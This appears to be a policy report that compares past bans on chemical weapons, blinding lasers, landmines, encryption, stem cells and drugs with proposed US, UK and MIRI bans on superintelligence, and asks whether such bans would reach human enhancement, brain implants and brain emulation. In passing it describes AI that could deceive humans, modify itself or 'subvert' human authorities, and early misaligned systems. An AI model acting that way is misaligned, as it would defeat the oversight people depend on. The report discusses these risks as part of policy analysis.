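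The convention has mostly held. Members declared 97 production facilities and more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023. But Syria's government used sarin and chlorine in its civil war, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever carried one out.

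Sandberg's condition about visible infrastructure fits large stockpiles much better than small batches. An army needs factories and depots to make and store enough gas for a war, but a terrorist does not. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* includes small laboratories and even homes among the places where people could make chemical weapons.

Low demand probably helped as well. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes chemical weapons as unreliable and difficult to control, which made it easier for governments to give them up. Scharre and Lamberth think gas has more military value than this suggests, since the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks. They argue that armies held back mainly because they feared retaliation in kind. Syria's government used gas against people who could not retaliate that way.

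### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them on a battlefield. A Chinese company was already marketing one, and the United States had been developing another.

The protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves a person worse than 20/200 on an eye chart with both eyes. The ban therefore depends on both what the weapon was designed to do and a measurable degree of sight loss. Armies may still use dazzlers, lasers that blind people temporarily, and accidental eye injuries from range-finding lasers do not break the protocol.

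Scharre and Lamberth think rules about the intent of a new weapon last better than rules about its technical details, because nobody can predict how the details will change. The protocol against blinding lasers has held, but it has not had a hard test. Armies gave up little by accepting it, because they could still use dazzlers, which put an enemy soldier out of action in much the same way.

Selective bans have a worse record in war than this case suggests. Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans on a weapon mostly worked, while rules that allowed it in some circumstances mostly failed. Of the 44 historical attempts they summarize, they class only three as regulating a weapon's use instead of banning or limiting it. The rules for submarines and landmines failed, and those for incendiary weapons had mixed success.

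In 1980 governments agreed to rules on how armies could use landmines, but the rules did not work. In 1997 many of the same governments banned anti-personnel mines completely, and members have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million. The definitions in the 1997 ban still create exceptions. For instance, an anti-vehicle mine does not count as an anti-personnel mine, even if it has a device that kills anyone who tries to move it. The treaty is therefore legally a selective ban, but it is easy to explain as "no landmines".

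Scharre and Lamberth mentioned in 2022 that Finland had considered leaving the mine treaty. By February 2026 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all left. The treaty had not changed, but these countries wanted mines more than before, to defend their borders against Russia.

Complicated rules are easier to keep in peacetime, when there is less pressure to cheat and an authority can check each case. Britain's licensing rules for mitochondrial donation are more complicated than any of these treaties, but clinics are known to have followed them.

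### Encryption

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Such software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies could sell it freely at home, but for most foreign customers they had to limit the key to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days by using idle computers to try the possible values. The same method would not have worked on the 128-bit keys that Americans could buy.

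The US government could not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed PGP's code in books, which they could legally export, and scanned the pages in Europe. Programmers in other countries also wrote their own encryption software. In January 2000 the government removed most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

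Sandberg counts this as a failed ban, and blames the portability of code and the growth of online trade. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) counts it as a success that slowed the spread of encryption to hostile states. Both views are partly right. Large software companies obeyed the rules, so for several years most people abroad got web browsers with weak encryption. But a hostile government could use PGP or hire its own mathematicians, so it was among the users the rules affected least.

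The rules also weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

### Embryonic stem cells

Congress has refused since 1996 to fund research that destroys human embryos, but this did not stop privately funded work. In 1998 James Thomson's team in Wisconsin used private money to isolate human embryonic stem cells.

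In August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for research on stem cell lines that already existed, because the embryos they came from had already been destroyed. Officials counted about 60 such lines, but only around 20 proved usable. Laboratories that wanted to study newer lines had to buy separate equipment with private money. States also funded the research, partly to stop scientists from moving abroad, and Californians voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion on it. In 2009, President Barack Obama opened federal grants to research on newer lines, though the grants still could not pay for destroying embryos.

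The policy kept taxpayers' money out of research that many taxpayers considered wrong, and it was simple to enforce because the government controlled its own grants. But it protected embryos poorly, because scientists had other sources of money. Britain's licensing system permits more embryo research but has more control over it, because it covers every laboratory regardless of who pays.

### Illegal drugs and psychedelic research

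Drugs meet all of Sandberg's conditions for failure. People can grow or make them in small, hidden places. Demand is strong, and the trade involves many countries, suppliers and customers. The United Nations estimated that 316 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2023, about 6% of those aged 15 to 64.

Prohibition may still limit use, since it raises prices and prevents advertising. But it has also encouraged invention. Sandberg mentions new ways of making the opioid fentanyl, and designer drugs, whose makers alter a banned molecule just enough that the ban no longer covers it.

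After governments restricted psychedelics, legitimate research on them fell much more than illegal use did. In the 1950s and early 1960s, psychiatrists gave LSD and similar drugs to tens of thousands of patients and published more than a thousand papers. In 1970 the United States put LSD and psilocybin in Schedule I, the strictest class, reserved for drugs with no accepted medical use. A UN treaty followed in 1971. Scientists could still study the drugs if they had a special licence, secure storage and an approved supplier, but few universities or funders wanted to be involved. Research on patients almost stopped for two decades.

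The law was only one cause of the decline in research. The drug company Sandoz stopped supplying LSD in 1965. American rules from 1962 also required more rigorous trials, which are difficult with psychedelics because patients can usually tell whether they have taken a placebo. Research began to revive in the 1990s without a change in the law. Both drugs were still in Schedule I, but regulators and universities had become willing to approve trials again.

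A ban on cognitive enhancement drugs could similarly stop the trials that would show whether the drugs are safe, while students continued to take them.

### How the cases compare

No country bans frontier AI training, the process that produces the most capable AI models, but one can still judge how well a ban would fit Sandberg's conditions. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that such training may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of more powerful AI.

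The scores in this table are rough judgements, and readers could reasonably change several of them.

| Technology | Large or visible? | Low demand? | Single point of enforcement? | How well the restriction has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Large stocks yes, small batches no | Mostly | Partly: one inspectorate, but each state enforces | Well, with some serious violations |
| Blinding lasers | Partly | Yes | No | Well |
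| Encryption exports | No | No | No, because foreigners could write their own | Badly, though it weakened commercial products |
| Embryonic stem cell funding | Yes | No | Only for federal money | Well for federal money, but research continued |
| Illegal drugs | No | No | No | Badly for use, but lawful research fell sharply |
| Heritable editing | Partly: it needs a fertility clinic | Yes, so far | Only within some countries | Well, with one known violator |
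| Doping | No | No | Partly: one set of rules, many testing bodies | Badly, though it probably lowers doses |
| Implants for enhancement | Yes: they need brain surgery | Yes, so far | Yes, within each country | Well, but nobody has much to gain by breaking it |
| Frontier AI training | Yes, for now | No | Partly: few chip makers, but rival governments | No ban to judge |

The level of demand best matches how well the restrictions held. The four restrictions on technologies with little demand have held well. Where demand was strong, people broke the rule or found a lawful way around it. Central enforcement seems to matter less by itself, since sport has common rules and far more enforcement than the laser protocol, yet its restrictions have held less well.

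This pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants to ban frontier AI training, because companies and governments want more capable models. Nuclear weapons are a more hopeful precedent. In the 1960s, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have them within a few decades, but today nine do. Governments wanted the bomb, but enriching uranium or making plutonium takes large, specialised plants that inspectors and spies can find. Sandberg thinks political pressure did more to limit the bomb's spread than legal restrictions did.

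Even so, four more countries acquired nuclear weapons after the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. AI Impacts considers it possible that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. If so, even a few violations of a ban on AI training could be too many.

AI training may also become easier to hide. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one would take about 410 of the same chips in five years at the slowest of those rates, or about 28 in two years at the fastest. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore also ban research that makes chips or training more efficient.

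Running a finished model is already much harder to control than training one. Barnett says that a few chips can be enough to run a model, and that the files for the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Restricting AI therefore resembles restricting uranium enrichment before anyone has trained a dangerous model, but is more like restricting encryption once people have copied the model's files.

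Sandberg's conditions don't cover whether an inspector can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, which is especially important for human enhancement. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call this distinguishability, and consider it alongside how deeply a technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. A scan can easily show that a person has a brain implant, but it may not show whether the implant treats a disability or improves a normal memory.

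### Problems with drawing lessons from these cases

The table has only eight cases for testing three conditions, leaving out AI training, which nobody has banned. Even if each condition could only be met or not met, there would be eight possible combinations, an average of one case for each. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, technologies that need large plants usually have fewer producers, so it is hard to tell which feature helped a ban hold.

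Sandberg worked out his conditions from a list that included chemical weapons, blinding lasers, encryption, stem cells and drugs, so those five cases should fit. Doping and brain implants are better tests because he did not use them. Doping fits well. Implants fit too, but low demand could explain this without the other two conditions.

The choice of cases is another problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* says that researchers brainstormed, asked other people for ideas, and chose promising examples of technologies that people had resisted. That is a reasonable way to learn how resistance works, but it cannot show how often resistance succeeds. Measuring that would also require cases in which people objected and the technology spread anyway, such as IVF. Many theologians and doctors condemned IVF in the 1970s, and the US government declined to fund research on it,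 but private clinics made it routine.

Low demand can also make a law look more effective than it is. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but Sandberg attributes the success of reproductive cloning bans only to a lack of demand. A ban can appear secure for years until countries need what they gave up, as the departures from the mine treaty show.

Historical comparisons are still useful despite these problems. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that many of their lessons do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some of these lessons are warnings. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Any country that now leads in AI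 could meet the same suspicion if it proposed a ban.

### Does delay matter if the technology will come anyway?

Some people doubt that bans can do more than postpone a technology. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) presents this idea as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A neglected line of research becomes easier as general knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. Charles Babbage could not complete his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, but by 1991 engineers had built most of one.

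Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. The conjecture is also hard to test because it sets no deadline. If a banned technology has not appeared after a century, a believer can still say it will appear later.

Bans may still work even if the conjecture is true, because people may have a capability and not use it. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned from body cells, which suggests that human cloning is within reach, yet no clinic offers it.

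The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Bostrom (2019) argues for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, a principle he calls differential technological development. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, for instance, because a smaller and cheaper process would help countries build bombs in secret but reduce the price of nuclear energy only slightly. Sandberg suggests that if people had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, they could have prevented the epidemics that killed much of the population of the Americas. Cryptographers are now trying to introduce new codes before anyone has a quantum computer that can break the present ones.

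How much a delay achieves depends on why people object to the technology. A delay can be enough if they worry about safety. If they object to heritable editing because only rich parents could afford it, a delay helps only if governments use the time to widen access. If they think nobody should choose a child's genes, even a long delay only postpones what they consider wrong.

Delay can also cause harm. Patients may wait longer for treatments, and Sandberg describes a similar argument about AI. A safe superintelligent system might protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so a long delay would prolong people's exposure to them. Researchers disagree about whether this outweighs the danger of building it too soon. Bostrom accepts that delay alone does not remove a lasting threat if protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

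Governments also have to recognise which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design stealth bombers. Sandberg puts human enhancement among the technologies whose overall effect people still dispute, so governments cannot decide from differential development alone whether to slow it down or speed it up.

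## Would a ban on advanced AI extend to human augmentation?

A ban on advanced AI probably wouldn't extend to human augmentation automatically. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed banning artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks. Neither bill's definition covers a human being, however intelligent. The definitions are less clear about a person linked to an AI by an implant, and the American one would probably cover a computer emulation of a human brain. Legislators might also restrict augmentation separately, depending on why they wanted to restrict AI.

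### What the proposals would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

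The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical account. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

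The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate moratorium on developing other advanced AI would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI.

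The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines the systems it would ban by the harm they could do. It covers AI systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government thinks it is the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

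The third text is MIRI's draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the treaty's main limits apply to hardware and training:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
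- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Governments would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

The treaty is a moratorium. Its drafters suggest several conditions for lifting it, including that alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has been solving problems for years. They think this could take decades.

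The table applies each proposal to three kinds of augmented mind.

| | Enhanced human | Person linked to an AI by an implant | Emulation of a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill | Not covered | Covers the AI if it is capable enough. Silent on what the two can do together. | Probably covered, even if it is no cleverer than an ordinary person |
| UK bill | Not covered | Covers the AI if it could defeat human authorities. Silent on the pair. | Silent. Covered only if it counts as AI and could defeat human authorities. |
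| Draft treaty | Not covered | Limits the AI's chips and training, not the implant | Limits the chips. Silent on the emulation itself. |

### An enhanced human

All three proposals apply to AI systems, and a person who takes a drug or who developed from an edited embryo is not one. Two of the verbs in the American bill would also make little sense if applied to people, since nobody can lawfully possess or fund a person as a product.

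Governments ban some objects because of what those objects could do, but normally punish people only for what they have done, attempted or planned. Without the words "AI systems", the British definition could describe a gifted coup leader. Britain would not act against that person until they took some step towards a coup.

Human enhancement could still change which AI systems the American definition covers, because the definition compares AI with "human" performance. The sponsors' summary does not specify whether this means the average adult, the best expert, or only people without enhancements. If a court chose the best expert, and enhancement made the best experts better, more capable AI would become legal.

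### A person linked to an AI by an implant

Today's brain implants already use AI to interpret brain signals. This software does one narrow task and comes nowhere near matching humans across a broad range of tasks. But speech decoders also adjust themselves as the brain's signals drift from day to day, and the American bill lists the capacity to modify one's own functions as a precursor trait. A court would probably find that such adjustment could not lead to superintelligence, but a manufacturer whose staff faced 20 years in prison might still want an explicit exemption.

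A ban on an AI would apply whether people used it through an implant or a keyboard.

A closer partnership would be harder to classify. Suppose an AI has an excellent memory but plans badly, and a fast implant lets a person's brain do the planning. The AI alone might stay below the legal limit while the pair outperformed any human. A prosecutor could argue that the pair is a single AI system. But on that reasoning a chess player with a laptop might be one too, and courts would be reluctant to treat part of a citizen as a prohibited machine. Neither bill's published definition deals with this case. The draft treaty is clearer because its main limits depend on the number of chips and training operations, not on what the pair can achieve. It would allow the link if the AI had been trained within those limits.

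### A computer emulation of a brain

Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its activity on a computer. If it worked, the program would think, remember and respond as the original person did. Nobody is close to doing this for a human. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with learning.

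An emulation would fit the American bill's definition well. It would run on a computer, and a 2018 federal defence law already counts any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human" as AI. The Sanders bill might define AI differently, but the sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, and a faithful emulation of an ordinary person would match it. News reports that shortened the definition to AI that "exceeds" human ability left out "match", the word that would cover such an emulation.

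A ban based on the precursor traits would also cover an emulation of a person, because almost any adult can deceive people, and a copy of an AI researcher could help to automate AI research.

The British definition is narrower. An emulation of a retired teacher would not threaten the authorities, but thousands of copies of a skilled hacker might.

Whether the draft treaty would restrict a brain emulation would depend on how much computing power the emulation needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that a fairly simple emulation, which tracked only when each neuron fired, would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵, so the emulation would need about 1,000 of them, over 60 times as many as the treaty would allow outside a monitored facility. It would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but the treaty's limit on operations applies to training, and it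 is unclear whether running an emulation that learns counts as training. A more detailed emulation might need 10,000 times as much computing power, so only a large data centre could attempt it.

An emulation also raises a moral problem that ordinary AI may not. The new American department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and if emulations are conscious, destroying one could mean killing somebody. The law might offer the emulation little protection. Utah, for example, passed a law in 2024 that forbids its courts and agencies from recognising AI as a legal person.

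### Could more capable people do more harm?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known version of this argument in 2008, although Savulescu usually defends enhancement. They reasoned that science keeps bringing weapons of mass destruction within reach of smaller groups, and that cognitive enhancement would speed up science. A few malicious people could do enormous damage even if most enhanced people were decent. Persson and Savulescu concluded that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement unless people also became morally better, perhaps through biomedical treatment, which they thought was a distant prospect. They did not claim that this reason outweighed the benefits, nor did they call for a ban.

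The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that skill can affect how much harm a group does. Its trained chemists made the sarin that killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, partly because its members lacked the expertise, and with better scientists it might have killed far more people.

A small average gain in intelligence can also greatly increase the number of people with very high intelligence. About 0.135% of people have an IQ above 145, three standard deviations above the average of 100. If everyone gained four points, roughly what a couple might hope for from choosing among five embryos, that share would more than double, to about 0.31%. But if only one child in 100 had that gain, the number of people above 145 would rise by little more than 1%. For many years, expanding a country's universities would do far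 more than embryo selection to increase the number of people with the talent to do dangerous work.

Enhancement would also help people who design vaccines and catch terrorists. Elizabeth Fenton, a bioethicist, replied to Persson and Savulescu in 2010 that too little scientific progress might endanger humanity more than too much, and that moral enhancement itself would depend on such progress. The result depends on whether attack or defence is easier for each weapon, so counting good and bad people can't settle the question.

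Persson and Savulescu's fear resembles one behind the American bill, which bans AI that could help people design weapons, but the scale is very different. A company can give millions of people access to a dangerous model within a day, while an enhanced chemist is a single person who still needs materials, a laboratory and time, and whom the police can arrest. Governments can also restrict nerve agent ingredients and dangerous viruses regardless of the buyer's intelligence. The argument is therefore a weak reason to restrict modest enhancement, though it would be much stronger if a technology could quickly produce many people far more able than anyone alive.

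### Would enhanced minds be safe?

Some people who worry about AI think biology could produce a similar runaway process, sometimes called a "biosingularity". Enhanced scientists would invent better enhancements, their successors would invent better ones still, and eventually unenhanced people would have no control over what happened. If it is reckless to build AI because nobody understands its goals, they ask why it would be safe to create people whose goals nobody can predict.

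The comparison between advanced AI and genetic enhancement has some force. One objection to AI in the MIRI treaty is that engineers do not write an AI's goals by hand and cannot read them from the numbers inside it. Parents and doctors likewise cannot write a child's goals into a genome or read them from it. Some genetic variants associated with higher intelligence are also associated with autism, so a clinic that selects for one trait may unintentionally change others.

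But enhanced humans would start much closer to ordinary people than an AI does. They would have human bodies and emotions, grow up in families and depend on others for many years. Very intelligent people are not generally crueller than anyone else, which is good evidence that gaining five or ten IQ points would not make a child crueller. It is much weaker evidence about people far outside the present human range, because nobody has observed such a person.

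The speed of improvement matters as much as values. With genetic enhancement, each round of improvement would take about 20 years, because the enhanced children would have to grow up before they could improve the method. That would give other people time to notice problems and change the rules. Implants could shorten the cycle because an engineer can update software in an adult. However, no implant yet makes healthy people more intelligent.

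Emulations would remove most of these safeguards. A company could copy an emulation overnight, run it faster than a biological brain, and edit it like other software. At 100 times the speed of a biological brain, it would experience a century in a year. It would begin with human values, but nobody knows how well those would survive repeated editing and life without a body. The biosingularity objection therefore applies strongly to emulation but only weakly to embryo selection, and a law that treated them alike would be too lax on the first or too strict on the second.

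"Alignment" also means something different for people. An engineer may retrain an AI or switch it off, but a government that tried to install approved values in a citizen's brain would be committing the kind of abuse that many opponents of enhancement fear.

### Opponents of transhumanism

Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Some prominent critics of AI also reject that aim. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said in a September 2025 speech that AI development was following transhumanist ideas, which he considered incompatible with American ones. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, whose programme *War Room* campaigns against transhumanism, signed a 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

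Hawley's legislation has been narrower than his speech. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. Its text, published by congress.wiki, defines AI as technology that enables "a device or software" to do certain things, so it does not cover enhanced people.

The Catholic Church also has concerns about both AI and human enhancement. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Church's objection to genetic enhancement is much older and does not depend on a ban on AI. *Dignitas Personae* (2008), from the Vatican's doctrinal office, accepts somatic gene therapy in principle but rejects genetic engineering for purposes other than treatment, partly because it would favour some people's qualities over others' and undermine human equality. It also rejects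 IVF, and therefore embryo selection.

How far opposition to AI extends to human augmentation depends on the reason for it. People who object that machines would devalue human beings can easily make the same objection to designer babies, but those who fear losing control of a machine have less reason to oppose a memory drug.

A third reason, distrust of powerful companies, could apply to both AI and augmentation. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, warns against leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". Some of the same businessmen are funding augmentation, including Elon Musk through Neuralink and Sam Altman through Preventive. Voters who do not trust them to build superintelligence may not trust them to sell intelligence to the rich. But Sanders and Casar did not draw that conclusion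 in their bill, and their opposition to control by a few rich owners could lead to public funding for enhancement instead of a ban.

### Smarter people to solve alignment

Some of the strongest supporters of an AI ban want more human enhancement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development, and they see making humans smarter as one way to solve alignment during the halt. They think researchers may get only one chance with a superintelligent system, and that today's researchers cannot reliably tell when a promising plan will fail. Smarter people might be better judges of their own ideas.

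Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who writes as TsviBT, compared ways to raise human intelligence in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants to produce many people who are exceptionally good at solving hard problems, and thinks genetic methods used before birth are the most promising. One idea is to repeat embryo selection in the laboratory. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, use these to make new embryos, and select again. Several rounds could in theory raise intelligence far more than the few IQ points available from one. Scientists have made mouse eggs from stem cells, but the human version is still experimental.

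These methods are slow. A child conceived with today's embryo selection at the end of 2026 would turn 25 in 2052. If a much stronger method took ten years to develop, the first people to benefit from it would turn 25 in about 2062. Some would do good research by 20, but many would choose other careers, and nobody could rightly force them to study AI.

A halt on AI would have to last that long, and better algorithms would make it harder to enforce each year. Even at a threefold improvement a year, the rate MIRI cites, the computation needed to train a given AI would fall by a factor of about 850 billion in 25 years. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a much smaller fall would let people train dangerous models on home computers, so the plan depends heavily on the treaty's limits on research. For comparison, the treaty against landmines began to lose members in its third decade.

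Supporters can reply that a long halt is necessary anyway. The MIRI draft expresses doubt that five years would be enough, and if alignment takes 40 years, children born early in the halt could work on it during the second half. That is a reasonable argument for starting enhancement soon, but it does not show that enhancement would help more than other uses of the time.

Recruiting highly intelligent people to work on alignment would be faster than augmentation, for instance. If the usual IQ distribution held worldwide, about 11 million people alive now would have an IQ above 145, and very few of them work on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that the problem needs people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but nobody has shown that it does. Progress could depend more on experiments, money or good institutions than on exceptional intelligence.

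Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. In 2023 the writers GeneSmith and kman proposed editing many intelligence-related gene variants in the brain cells of living adults. Doctors would have to deliver a gene editor safely to billions of cells, and many of those variants may have most of their effect while the brain is developing.

Another possibility is to have AI do the alignment research. The MIRI draft rejects this as a gamble, because early systems capable of the work might be misaligned. People who accept that risk see less need for enhanced humans or a long halt.

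Enhancement could also backfire by speeding up AI development. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that more intelligent people would probably develop advanced AI sooner but would also be better at making it safe, and on balance he favoured enhancement. The faster development would matter less if a ban held, but a secret project that evaded the ban could recruit enhanced researchers too.

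Musk has long argued for brain implants by saying that people need to merge with AI to avoid being left behind by it. If governments prevented superintelligence, that argument would be much weaker, while the reason given by Yudkowsky and Soares would become stronger.

### Leaving enhancement for later

Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask other opponents of superintelligence to support enhancement. They argue that people can agree to stop superintelligence and still disagree about what humanity should do next. This is politically sensible, because an alliance that includes both Bannon and MIRI would be hard to hold together if its first bill had to settle the future of human genetics. The proposed UN treaty against reproductive cloning failed for a similar reason, after some countries insisted that it ban research cloning too.

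Postponing a decision still favours one side in practice. Most countries with a policy on heritable editing already forbid it, and those bans stay in force while legislators wait. Every year of delay also moves the first enhanced adults a year further away. Yudkowsky and Soares may have to accept that delay to get a ban on AI, but it is a real drawback if they are right that smarter people are needed. Opponents of enhancement face the opposite risk, because embryo selection is legal in the United States and could become an ordinary part of IVF before Congress debates it.

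The disagreement would return when governments considered ending the halt. If enhanced researchers said they had solved alignment, everyone else would have to decide whether to trust a solution they might not understand.

### From one ban to the other

An AI ban could lead to limits on augmentation in several ways. Some parts of those routes already exist, and others are guesses.

| Step | Documented or conjecture? |
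|---|---|
| Legislators propose banning superintelligence | Documented in the United States and Britain, though neither bill is law |
| Such a ban covers brain emulations | Likely from the sponsors' summary of the US bill, but no court has considered it |
| Some opponents of advanced AI also oppose enhancement | Documented for Hawley and Bannon |
| After winning an AI ban, they get a law against augmentation | Conjecture |
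| A halt makes people want augmentation more, and governments respond with limits | Conjecture, though some supporters of a halt do want more enhancement |
| Limits on AI research spread to brain research | Partly documented, since the draft treaty allows wider limits on AI research, but their use against neuroscience is conjecture |

For the fourth step, Hawley and Bannon would have to win over allies who joined them only because they feared losing control of AI, and some of those allies would oppose limits on augmentation. A shocking event, such as an implant making its users violent, could change this, but it could also lead to a law whether or not AI was restricted.

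If a country restricted both technologies, the AI ban would not necessarily be the reason it restricted augmentation. Governments forbade heritable genome editing, and China's ethics commission urged moderation in brain augmentation, when there was no ban on superintelligence to follow. Concerns about safety, fairness and pressure on other people were enough to prompt these decisions.

A ban's spread to brain research has attracted less attention than other routes to limits on augmentation, but it would require the fewest political changes. MIRI's draft agreement would allow its research limits to expand to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Artificial neural networks began as a simplified model of the brain, and a detailed account of how people learn so much from so few examples could help engineers build AI that needs far fewer chips, so an inspector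 would have good reason to worry about such a discovery. The same research could help doctors design a memory implant or restore speech after a stroke. The drafters want the limits to be narrow and expect negligible side effects outside AI, but officials would have to decide which neuroscience was safe to publish. A cautious official could delay work on augmentation for years, even if no legislator had voted against it.

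## How could a selective ban on augmentation be written?

A ban on AI would not cover most human augmentation, so a legislature that wanted to restrict augmentation would need a separate law. Its drafters would have to choose a criterion for which uses to ban, and any criterion would allow some uses they wanted to stop or ban some they wanted to keep.

### Six designs and seven test cases

The simplest designs are these:

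- a ban by purpose, which forbids any intervention that does not treat or prevent an illness
- a ban by technique, which forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and leaves other techniques alone
- a cap on effect, which forbids raising anyone's mental ability by more than half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points
- a rule about providers, under which only licensed clinics and doctors may offer augmentation
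- a ban on coercion, which forbids requiring another person to accept augmentation
- a ten-year moratorium on brain implants for healthy people and on pregnancies with edited embryos, after which legislators review it.

The table applies each design to the same seven cases. Two of the cases, the memory implant and the fast link to an AI model, do not yet exist in a form that would help healthy people. The heart-disease edit switches off PCSK9, the cholesterol gene that the Columbia team edited in embryos. Companies have tested a similar edit in the livers of adults.

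The verdicts are this report's own analysis, not the findings of a court or a study, and lawyers could dispute several of them. They cover only the design and don't account for other laws, such as those on prescriptions and device approval.

| Test case | Purpose | Technique | Effect | Provider | Coercion | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant for a Parkinson's patient | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows in a licensed clinic | Allows | Allows |
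| Memory implant made for dementia, sold to a healthy person | Forbids | Allows | Depends on the gain | Allows in a licensed clinic | Allows | Forbids until review |
| Healthy person's implant linked to an AI model | Forbids | Allows | Unclear | Allows in a licensed clinic | Allows | Forbids until review |
| Embryo selection for intelligence | Forbids | Allows | Allows | Allows in a licensed clinic | Allows | Allows |
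| Edit that lowers heart-disease risk | Allows if prevention counts as medical | Forbids in embryos, allows in adults | Allows | Allows in a licensed clinic | Allows | Forbids in embryos until review, allows in adults |
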